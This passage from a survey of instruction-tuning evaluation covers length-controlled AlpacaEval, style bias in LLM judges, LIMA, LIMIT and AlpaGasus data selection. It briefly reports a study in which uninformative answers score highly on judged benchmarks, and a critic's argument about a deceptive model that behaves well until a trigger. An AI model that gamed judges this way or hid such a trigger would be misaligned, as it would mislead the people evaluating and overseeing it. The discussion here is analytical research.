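The model term measures how good the tested model is relative to the reference model, apart from the effects of length and prompt. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ is the strength of the length effect for this model. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, each further increase in length matters less. In the prompt term, $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the prompt is for the reference model, and the $\psi$ values let that difficulty affect models differently. Dubois and colleagues estimated the $\gamma_x$ values once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model does not change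 older scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the prompts:

$$\text{WR}^{LC} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. The reference model scores 50% against itself, and swapping it with the model being tested turns a score of 30% into 70%.

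An invented example shows how much the length term can matter. Two models have the same model term, −1.0, and the same length coefficient, 1.0. The first model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference's, which adds $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, while the second's are one standard deviation shorter, which subtracts 0.76. The prompt term is +0.5 on the first of two prompts, where the reference is weak, and −0.5 on the second, where it is strong.

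| | First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-winded model, raw | σ(0.26) = 56.5% | σ(−0.74) = 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Brief model, raw | σ(−1.26) = 22.1% | σ(−2.26) = 9.4% | 15.8% |
| Either model, length term at zero | σ(−0.5) = 37.8% | σ(−1.5) = 18.2% | 28.0% |

The raw win rates differ by almost 29 points, but the two models tie when the regression's length term is set to zero.

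The correction's length coefficient is estimated from whether a model wins more often on the prompts where its answers are relatively long. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the reference answers, few prompts have two answers of similar length, so the corrected score is partly an extrapolation.

The length correction can also fail when length and quality are linked. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers that were about as long as the reference answers. Without a penalty on the length coefficient, the regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty to keep the coefficient small lowered the inflated win rate to 12.2%.

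### How well the correction works

To see how easily a model could gain from wordiness, Dubois and colleagues told models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while still including the necessary information. The figures are win rates in per cent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
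|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by as much as 41 points, but the range was only about 10 points after the length correction. Averaged over models, the spread between the three prompts fell from 25% of the score to 10%. The correction removed nearly all of the effect for Mixtral but only narrowed Claude 2.1's range from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining effect may be a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

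The other test was agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. With the correction, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is good evidence that the correction doesn't harm the ranking, but weaker evidence that it improves it, because the p-value for the difference was 0.07. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, and a benchmark can rank such models correctly without being able to order two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

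If a subset beats the full pool on AlpacaEval's raw win rate but not on the length-controlled one, its longer answers probably explain the win. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a model that scored poorly on the length-controlled rate after training on GPT-4o's preferences, and attributes this to the training making its answers about 200 characters longer, which the correction then penalized. MT-Bench has no such correction, so comparisons of its scores should include the average length of each model's answers.

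### What the correction leaves in

Length is the only feature of style in the regression, so other biases can still influence the length-controlled win rate. AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge preferred an answer with a list to one without in 69% of cases, compared with 61% for people. AlpacaEval's developers also noticed that judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and tended to favour models similar to themselves. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that uninformative answers can score highly on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

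A regression can control for formatting in the same way as length. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, added terms for headings, bold text and lists to the scoring of Arena-Hard-Auto, a newer judged benchmark. Without these controls, telling Llama-3.1-70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With them, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8. But telling the model to use more formatting gave a controlled score of 34.9, five points lower than telling it to use none. The controls may over-correct, or the instruction may have made the answers worse. Neither set of controls includes tone, which is harder to count than headings.

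Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to measure how much weight judges give to tone and accuracy. They took the answers of a well-scoring model on Arena-Hard-Auto, altered all of them in one way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The table gives the share of the original score that was lost:

| Change to the answers | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
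| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Making one claim in every answer false lowered the model's score much less than making the answers sarcastic did. But the sarcasm affected the whole answer, and a judge without the right answer could easily miss a single false claim. The result may therefore reflect the judge's ability to detect errors as much as how heavily it penalizes them.

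Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to give each answer separate ratings for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the tested models, the overall verdict correlated on average at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. Each judge gave all its ratings together, so its overall impression may have shaped its rating for style. Feuer and colleagues caution that they tested only Arena-Hard-Auto and that other judged benchmarks may behave differently.

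### Learning the style without the knowledge

If judges reward style, and a model can learn style from little data, then models tuned on small datasets should do well on preference benchmarks, regardless of how much knowledge they gain. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) show this most clearly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

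Tests with fixed answers gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B's score fell from 17 to 10 and LLaMA-13B's from 20 to 15 after tuning on the broad collection of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT scored 31. The tuned models had learned ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model tuned on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. An authoritative tone took less data to learn. The share of answers with that tone rose from 57% to 99% after 20 million tokens and then stayed there.

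More conversations barely improved ratings from either crowd workers or GPT-4. A larger base model helped on both kinds of test. Tuning could improve factual scores when the data resembled the test. With 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions, LLaMA-7B scored 22 and LLaMA-13B scored 27.

These experiments show that ratings can level off as the data grow while knowledge stays flat or falls. Zheng and colleagues report a comparison that is closer to the question of subsets and full pools. They tuned LLaMA-7B on conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT, once with a hand-sized selection of 3,000 high-quality conversations and once with the whole collection:

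| Model | Tuning tokens | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base | none | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, all | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |

With about a seventy-seventh of the tokens, the selected set produced 98% of the full collection's improvement on MT-Bench and 18% of its improvement on MMLU. The 9.8-point gap between the two tuned models on MMLU is much larger than the sampling error, while the 0.05-point gap on MT-Bench is much smaller. On MT-Bench alone, 3,000 conversations would appear to match the full pool. There was no random baseline, so the table doesn't show whether any 3,000 conversations would have done as well.

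The two studies disagree about whether a larger set improves knowledge. Zheng and colleagues found that MMLU rose steadily with more ShareGPT data, while Gudibande and colleagues found no MMLU gain from a collection consisting largely of ShareGPT conversations. Their training settings differed, and Gudibande and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.002, which is very high for tuning all the weights of such a model and may have damaged some of what it knew. Part of the rise in Zheng and colleagues' scores may also reflect better handling of the multiple-choice format. Neither study tested these explanations. For reading data-selection papers, the most important point on which they agree is that a judged chat score can stay the same while a knowledge score changes a great deal, or the reverse.

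Feuer and colleagues found the same split between datasets. They tested models on Arena-Hard-Auto and on 19 benchmarks with fixed answers, which covered world knowledge, instruction following and safety. A Llama-3-8B model tuned on Magpie, a set of 450,000 synthetic examples, scored 18.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and one tuned on the 330,000 examples of the Tülu mixture scored 4.3. The Tülu model scored higher on the other three measures: 25.5 to 23.6 on world knowledge, 43.8 to 36.6 on instruction following, and 50.6 to 43.9 on safety.

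Feuer and colleagues found that, across many public datasets, size predicted scores on the fixed-answer benchmarks better than curation method did. They present this as evidence against the view that a thousand good examples are enough. Arena-Hard-Auto was the exception. But the datasets came from different sources, so they differed in more than size. Comparing subsets with the pool they came from would be a fairer test.

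### Whether researchers still use these benchmarks

The official AlpacaEval leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, and lists none of the leading models of 2026. Researchers still run the test themselves. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates, and *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) uses AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and judge as data for a statistical method. Researchers also still use MT-Bench, including in the *CyclicJudge* experiments with 2026 models.

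Papers now often report newer benchmarks alongside AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), for example, reports both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard-Auto from 200,000 questions that people had asked models on Chatbot Arena. They used a program to group the questions by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate how demanding they were, and kept 500 difficult ones. The judge model first writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. It compares the two answers in both orders and uses a five-point scale.

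Li and colleagues also measured how often each benchmark separated two models. They took 20 leading models of early 2024 and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs and length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2%. MT-Bench separated only 22.6%, although its ranking correlated at 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's. A benchmark that cannot separate most pairs of quite different models will very often show a tie between a model trained on a subset and one trained on the full pool.

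*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) addresses the choice of prompts. It points out that AlpacaEval includes more than 20 requests for recipes and questions as simple as the capital of Australia, while only 6% of its prompts involve coding and 3% mathematics. In Arena-Hard-Auto, by contrast, over 57% involve coding and debugging. WildBench has 1,024 tasks drawn from real conversations with chatbots, in roughly the same mix as users' requests. The judge works through a checklist of five to ten questions written for each task and compares the tested model with three reference models of different strength. To limit length bias, a narrow win becomes a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. This is simpler than a regression, but it does not adjust large wins, and the result depends on the chosen threshold.

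None of these designs removes the judge's own noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran the same comparisons with fixed versions of several judges and found that the rate of verdict changes varied about 40-fold among judges. On AlpacaEval, Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-3.3-70B were nearly tied, and a Gemini judge reversed their order in 4 of 10 repeats.

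## LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples against Alpaca's 52,000

LIMA is the best-known evidence that fine-tuning on a thousand examples can work as well as fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Zhou and colleagues built it to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with people. "Alignment" here covers instruction tuning and any later training on human preferences.

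The hypothesis predicts that small and large sets will tie on both kinds of benchmark, for different reasons. On MMLU and ARC, both should leave the model near its base score, apart from gains in handling the question format. On AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, both should raise the score greatly, because the base model can't yet answer like an assistant, and the small set should achieve nearly all of the improvement. A large set that raised the MMLU score far above the small set's would count against the hypothesis, unless practice with multiple-choice questions explained the gap. Zheng and colleagues found such a gap when they trained LLaMA-7B on ShareGPT conversations.

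### How Zhou and colleagues built LIMA

Of LIMA's 1,000 examples, 750 come from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves. They took the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an older collection of language tasks, and lightly edited some of them.

| Source | Examples | Average answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
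| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

LIMA took highly rated questions and the top answer to each from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Answers had to score at least 10 and be between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. LIMA excluded answers written in the first person because an assistant wouldn't write that way. Answers in the whole set average about 685 tokens, and more than half of the answer text comes from wikiHow.

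As LLaMA-65B trained on this set, it became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, but the answers it wrote got better. Worse prediction is normally a sign of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues therefore picked the checkpoint by hand, using 50 development prompts. They don't describe doing the same for the Alpaca model they trained as a comparison, so the choice of checkpoint may have favoured LIMA.

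### What people preferred

The main test had 300 prompts. A second group of the researchers wrote 230 of them, and the other 70 came from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside a rival's and chose the better one, or answered that neither was significantly better. One rival was LLaMA-65B tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. The others were commercial models of April 2023, including DaVinci003, which is OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *MetaAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists the shares of wins and losses, from which the other columns follow (all in per cent):

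| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 |
| Bard (Google) | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 |

With 300 prompts, the gap between wins and losses has a 95% interval of roughly ±10 points. LIMA's 27-point lead over Alpaca is far outside that range, but its 9-point lead over DaVinci003 and 9-point deficit against Bard are just inside it. GPT-4, given the same instructions as the crowd workers, produced largely the same pattern.

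The test prompts were fairly close to the training data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the people who wrote the training prompts had been in contact with those who wrote the test prompts. Of the 50 test prompts the researchers examined, 43 had a training example in a related format. They judged 88% of LIMA's answers to those 50 prompts acceptable, and 80% of its answers to 20 prompts without a related example. This suggests that the model had learned more than a few templates, although the sample of 20 is tiny.

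A small experiment on conversation supports the hypothesis better. LIMA's training set had no dialogues, and in ten test conversations the model failed in 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are too few to have taught the model much about the world. Half of MT-Bench's grades are for follow-up turns, so a model fine-tuned without dialogues could lose points there whatever the size of its training set.

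### Quality, diversity and quantity

Zhou and colleagues then varied the data while keeping the training settings fixed. They tuned LLaMA-7B and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of data quality, LIMA compared models trained on 2,000 filtered and 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples, and the model trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher. This is the closest LIMA comes to testing a selection method against a random baseline. However, the filter removes short answers, and ChatGPT, which graded the models' answers, was told to give the top grade only to those with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Some of the half-point gain may therefore come from length and layout.

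In the test of diversity, the filtered Stack Exchange set beat 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all how-to questions. Zhou and colleagues admit that the two sources may differ in other ways.

To test quantity, Zhou and colleagues increased the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16-fold and saw no improvement. Because the source stayed the same, this is cleaner evidence about quantity than the comparison with Alpaca. It shows a plateau in judged helpfulness, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also makes a claim about knowledge, but LIMA doesn't test it and reports no MMLU or ARC score for any of its models.

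### Why the Alpaca comparison says little about size

LIMA's examples are not a subset of Alpaca's. People wrote most of LIMA's answers, while text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's, and the two sets also differ in subject, length and tone. The human study therefore shows that 1,000 examples of one kind can beat 52,000 of another, but not that 51,000 of Alpaca's examples were unnecessary.

Alpaca was also trained to imitate text-davinci-003, so it is unlikely to write much better answers than that model, however many examples the training set contains. LIMA was competitive with text-davinci-003 in a direct comparison, so its win over Alpaca is not very surprising.

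Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, removed the difference in size by tuning 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. They reported results mainly for ten of the models. Alpaca and UltraChat, another general chat dataset, generally improved scores across 12 benchmarks, while LIMA gave no substantial gains. This is evidence against the idea that hand-picking made LIMA's examples exceptionally valuable. It doesn't contradict the human study, though, because only two of the benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, use a judge, and a broad average could hide an advantage in chat. Harada and colleagues also found that models gained more from data they could already predict well, which may put LIMA's human-written answers at a disadvantage.

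### The LessWrong critique

*MetaAI* objects most strongly to the absence of standard benchmarks. It argues that users care whether a chatbot can pass a medical exam or write working code, and that asking people which answer they prefer is a poor substitute for testing this. One commenter replied that MMLU measures capability, which alignment training rarely improves. This reply defends LIMA well as a chat model but does little to defend the hypothesis. If tuning leaves knowledge alone, LIMA and the Alpaca model should have had similar MMLU scores, and the test would have taken little compute.

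Another commenter thought human evaluation was better than most benchmarks, because benchmark questions may be badly designed or may have leaked into the training data. Both problems are real, but human preferences can't replace a knowledge test. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, crowd workers rated imitation models highly while those models' factual scores fell. The critic also wanted many more kinds of measurement. Zhou and colleagues reported several besides the preference study, including the dialogue and safety tests, but all of them relied on someone's judgement of free-form answers.

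The objection to the headline numbers is sound, because "equivalent or preferred to GPT-4 in 43% of cases" counts every tie in LIMA's favour. The critic estimated the results without ties by assuming that preferences follow a normal distribution and that workers declare a tie when the difference is small. On that estimate, LIMA wins 29% of the time against GPT-4, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. A commenter pointed out that GPT-4 was the strongest model available, so losing to it doesn't show that LIMA is weak. More importantly, the commercial models differ from LIMA in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Only Alpaca shares LIMA's base model, and LIMA still leads it after the correction.

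Average preference scores are a poor measure of how often a model gives rare harmful answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a further stage of training used for several of the commercial models, rewards answers that people prefer, but it is also meant to prevent these failures. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts, and it answered 80% of them safely with 13 safety examples in its training data. People who write their own test can easily write one their model passes. LIMA failed a fifth of this one, so it was not trivially easy, but without the other models' results nobody can tell whether 80% is good.

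Finally, the critic argued that no fine-tuning set can make a model safe, because every example in it would also fit a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger. A commenter answered that eliminating bad answers was never part of the hypothesis. The critic pointed to the hypothesis's corollary, in which a small set tunes a model "sufficiently", but conceded that Zhou and colleagues don't define the word. The argument applies to 52,000 examples as much as to 1,000, so it has no bearing on how many are needed.

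### LIMIT: the missing knowledge scores

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, ran the comparison that LIMA lacked. They tuned two open base models, each on either LIMA or a much larger instruction set. The larger set was Instruct-v1 (59,300 examples) for MPT-7B and Instruct-v3 (56,200 examples) for MPT-30B. The Instruct sets contain many short answers to factual and reading questions. The researchers also trained on random subsets of each Instruct set, alone and combined with LIMA.

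They scored knowledge and reasoning with the Eval Gauntlet, a suite of 34 benchmarks that includes MMLU and ARC. It rescales multiple-choice results to run from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. To measure chat quality, they used AlpacaEval's software to have GPT-4 compare pairs of answers. The prompts were LIMA's 300 test prompts, so the results are not AlpacaEval scores. The last column gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to that of the model tuned on LIMA alone.

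| Base and tuning data | Gauntlet average | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Preferred to LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B, untuned | 0.333 | 28.0 | 43.3 | – |
| LIMA, 1,000 | 0.341 | 29.0 | 45.9 | – |
| Random Instruct, 5,000 | 0.356 | 31.7 | 50.1 | 40.9 |
| Random Instruct, 5,000, plus LIMA | 0.349 | 30.8 | 49.2 | 65.1 |
| All of Instruct-v1 | 0.360 | 31.6 | 46.8 | 45.3 |
| MPT-30B, untuned | 0.429 | 48.3 | 52.4 | – |
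| LIMA, 1,000 | 0.439 | 46.8 | 57.5 | – |
| Random Instruct, 1,000 | 0.466 | 48.1 | 55.6 | 20.5 |
| Random Instruct, 1,000, plus LIMA | 0.452 | 48.5 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| All of Instruct-v3 | 0.461 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 39.3 |

Models tuned on LIMA score lower on MMLU than those tuned on the two large sets, by 2.6 points at 7B and 3.4 at 30B, but GPT-4 rates their answers higher than those from either large set. Tuning MPT-30B on LIMA slightly lowers its MMLU score. ARC-Challenge scores differ little between training sets. Among tuned models of the same size, only one gap exceeds the ±4 points of sampling error, and only slightly.

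Jha and colleagues conclude that a random 1,000 to 5,000 Instruct examples match the full set. That seems right for the Gauntlet average, and selection played no part in it because the subsets were random. At 30B, however, the full set leads the random 1,000 by 2.1 points on MMLU, more than sampling error would explain. In chat, GPT-4 preferred the full-set model to LIMA on 39.3% of prompts, but preferred the random-subset model to LIMA on only 20.5%. On this pool, a small random subset came closer to the full set on knowledge than on chat, the opposite of the usual pattern.

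Mixing the two kinds of data worked fairly well. At 7B, the mixture beat LIMA alone on 65.1% of prompts and achieved about 60% of the full set's Gauntlet gain over the untuned model. At 30B, a mixture of 2,000 examples nearly tied with LIMA alone in chat and achieved about 70% of the Gauntlet gain. When Jha and colleagues switched to prompts from the Instruct-v3 test set, the mixture still won at 7B in GPT-4's evaluations, but LIMA alone won 66.9% of the time at 30B.

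The length of training may explain part of the mixture's success. Jha and colleagues trained each model for up to ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best Gauntlet score, so they tuned partly on the test itself. For MPT-7B on LIMA, that checkpoint came after only about 83 updates, and the first 50 were a warm-up with a reduced learning rate. The 7B mixture had about 500 updates. LIMA alone might have done better in chat if its checkpoint had been chosen for chat, as Zhou and colleagues chose theirs.

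GPT-4 may also have chosen the LIMA models' answers for their style. Jha and colleagues noticed that these answers were longer and often used bullet points, but didn't measure average lengths. They also trained each model only once and didn't let the judge declare a tie.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

Some of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing base models with their tuned versions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that their next-token predictions are nearly the same at most positions in an answer, and that most of the differences are in stylistic tokens. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, researchers gave base models a few worked examples and rough hints about what to say, and the resulting answers were as similar to tuned models' answers as those are to each other. The hints may explain some of that similarity. Agreement on most tokens is also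 weaker evidence than it appears, because one different token in a calculation can make the whole answer wrong.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples exhaust what tuning can do. They trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

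$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted for each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. This can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, but there was no early plateau of the kind that Zhou and colleagues saw in helpfulness grades. Every set had three epochs, so the larger sets also had longer training.

Their most striking experiment compares two Llama-3-8B models, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the maths model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge with LIMA's own evaluation prompt, preferred the LIMA model's answer on 84.4% of the problems and the maths model's on 0.24%. On multi-step questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model, which was right 36% of the time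 against 21%. Because both training sets were the same size, the threefold difference in maths accuracy came from the content of the examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that the models' formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They then tuned models on 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. Accuracy on questions that required combining a new fact with an older one rose from 12% to 37% for the base model, and from 27% to 55% for a model that had first been trained on multi-step reasoning. So tuning can add knowledge when the examples contain it, though general chat sets rarely contain what MMLU tests.

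*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines "superficial" differently, as whatever can be achieved by changing only a model's final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. Changing this layer was enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but the model still did worse than the fully tuned one on maths problems and TruthfulQA. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses causal interventions on models' internal states at different stages of training. It finds that the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text but not for the models as a whole, because after post-training some of them had less of that information available when answering.

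Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts part of the hypothesis, that tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, but argues that doing so can take far more than a thousand examples. A few thousand are enough to change AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores, but often too few for harder skills.

Much of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that can be measured. They ask how short a program can be if it has access to a model's weights $\theta$ and must reach a score of at least $\delta$ on a task $T$:

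$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length of program } p : \text{score of } p \text{ on } T \text{ using } \theta \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many hard tasks once a pretrained model is available. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three base models tested exceeded 29.6% without adaptation.

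Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that this answers Raghavendra and colleagues, since a model can be easy to adapt to a good score and still need much more information to reach its best one. Their own measurements show how much information the last gains can take. The shortest program they found for Olmo3-7B's best GSM8K score took about 625 kilobytes, and SmolLM3, a smaller model, levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. These are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist. Matching a full pool means reaching the full-pool model's score, which may be in the range where small gains take much more information, so the hypothesis can be true in this sense while a small subset still falls short. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. Zhou and colleagues name that work as LIMA's main limitation, because writing and choosing such examples by hand takes a great deal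 of effort and is difficult to scale up.

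## Subsets of Alpaca's 52,000 examples

LIMA outperformed Alpaca, but it was still unclear how much of Alpaca's data a model needs. Several research groups have tested this by training one copy of a base model on part of the dataset and another on all of it.

The language model text-davinci-003 generated almost all of Alpaca by imitating 175 human-written examples. Stanford CRFM put the cost of reproducing the tuned model at under $600. That budget was too small to check 52,000 answers carefully, and the set has many errors. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) lists invented facts, wrong answers, empty answers, nonsensical instructions and requests that a text model cannot fulfil, such as generating images. The answer to a request for a company logo is a placeholder meaning no output. The answer to a question about whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable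 is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable."

A model tuned on Alpaca learns these errors. It also learns to write short answers, because Alpaca's answers average 51 tokens, about a tenth of the length of LIMA's. A subset can therefore beat the full pool fairly easily by leaving out wrong answers, or short ones, since judges favour length.

### Keeping the answers with the best grades

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, grade each example from 0 to 5 for accuracy, and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. They trained on this subset with Alpaca's training script, so a 7-billion-parameter model received about 211 updates instead of 1,219. Training took 14 minutes instead of 80 and cost about $5 instead of $27.

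The grader was good at catching errors but did not mark answers down for being short. It gave full marks for translating "Bonne chance" as "Good luck". A paragraph comparing commercial and investment banks got only 4, below the cut, because it lacked specific examples, although the grader called it mostly accurate. The 1,000 examples with the highest grades average 64 tokens per answer, barely more than Alpaca as a whole.

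If Alpaca is easy to improve because of its errors, selection should help less in a pool with fewer errors. Chen and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-GPT4, which keeps Alpaca's 52,000 instructions but has new answers from GPT-4. The same threshold kept 13,721 examples. The table totals GPT-4's verdicts on 730 prompts from four test sets. Its last column gives the winning score, which is 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons, so a score of 1 means wins and losses are equal.

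| Training set and base model | Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 9,000 chosen (Llama-2-7B) | All 52,000 | 296 | 214 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 chosen (Llama-2-7B) | Random 9,000 | 296 | 206 | 228 | 1.09 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 13,000 chosen (LLaMA-7B) | All 52,000 | 255 | 224 | 251 | 1.01 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 13,000 chosen (LLaMA-7B) | Random 13,000 | 286 | 226 | 218 | 1.09 |

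On the original Alpaca, the chosen 9,000 examples beat the full set by about as much as they beat a random 9,000, which suggests that the other 43,000 added little or nothing. On Alpaca-GPT4, which has better answers, the chosen subset has the same advantage over a random subset but no longer beats the full pool. The rest of that pool seems useful enough to cancel the benefit of selection.

Each winning score has a 95% interval of about ±0.06, so the drop from 1.10 to 1.01 is only just larger than the noise. The two experiments also used different base models. Results on Alpaca-GPT4 were uneven, with the subset losing to the full pool on two of the test sets and winning on the other two, by 35 to 15 on the smallest. Still, a quarter of the pool did about as well as all of it, which is closer to a true match than the win on the original Alpaca, where the full pool was a weak baseline.

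The choice of grader and criterion made less difference. With Claude 2 as the grader, about 8,000 selected examples beat the full Alpaca set on three of the four test sets. With GPT-3.5 grading helpfulness instead of accuracy, 2,000 examples did the same.

### Keeping the most difficult examples

*From Quantity to Quality* (2023) selects examples by how difficult they are for the model. Its measure, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares how well the model predicts an answer with and without the instruction:

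$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

Here $L(y \mid x)$ is the usual training loss on the answer $y$ given the instruction $x$, and $L(y)$ is the loss on the answer without the instruction. The score is near 0 when the instruction makes the answer easy to predict and near 1 when it hardly helps. A score near 1 is taken as a sign that the model still has something to learn from the example. A score above 1 means the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, so the two probably don't belong together.

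In this invented example, the instruction lowers the total loss by 12 in both cases:

| Answer | Tokens | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good luck.", as a translation | 3 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |
| A story about a lighthouse | 200 | 500 | 488 | 0.98 |

The method keeps the story and drops the translation. A story's earlier words predict much of what follows, so the instruction matters mainly near the beginning. IFD therefore tends to favour long answers, although length does not appear in the formula. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) uses a version that divides perplexities, which are exponentials of the average loss per token. This version would give scores of 0.02 and 0.94, in the same order.

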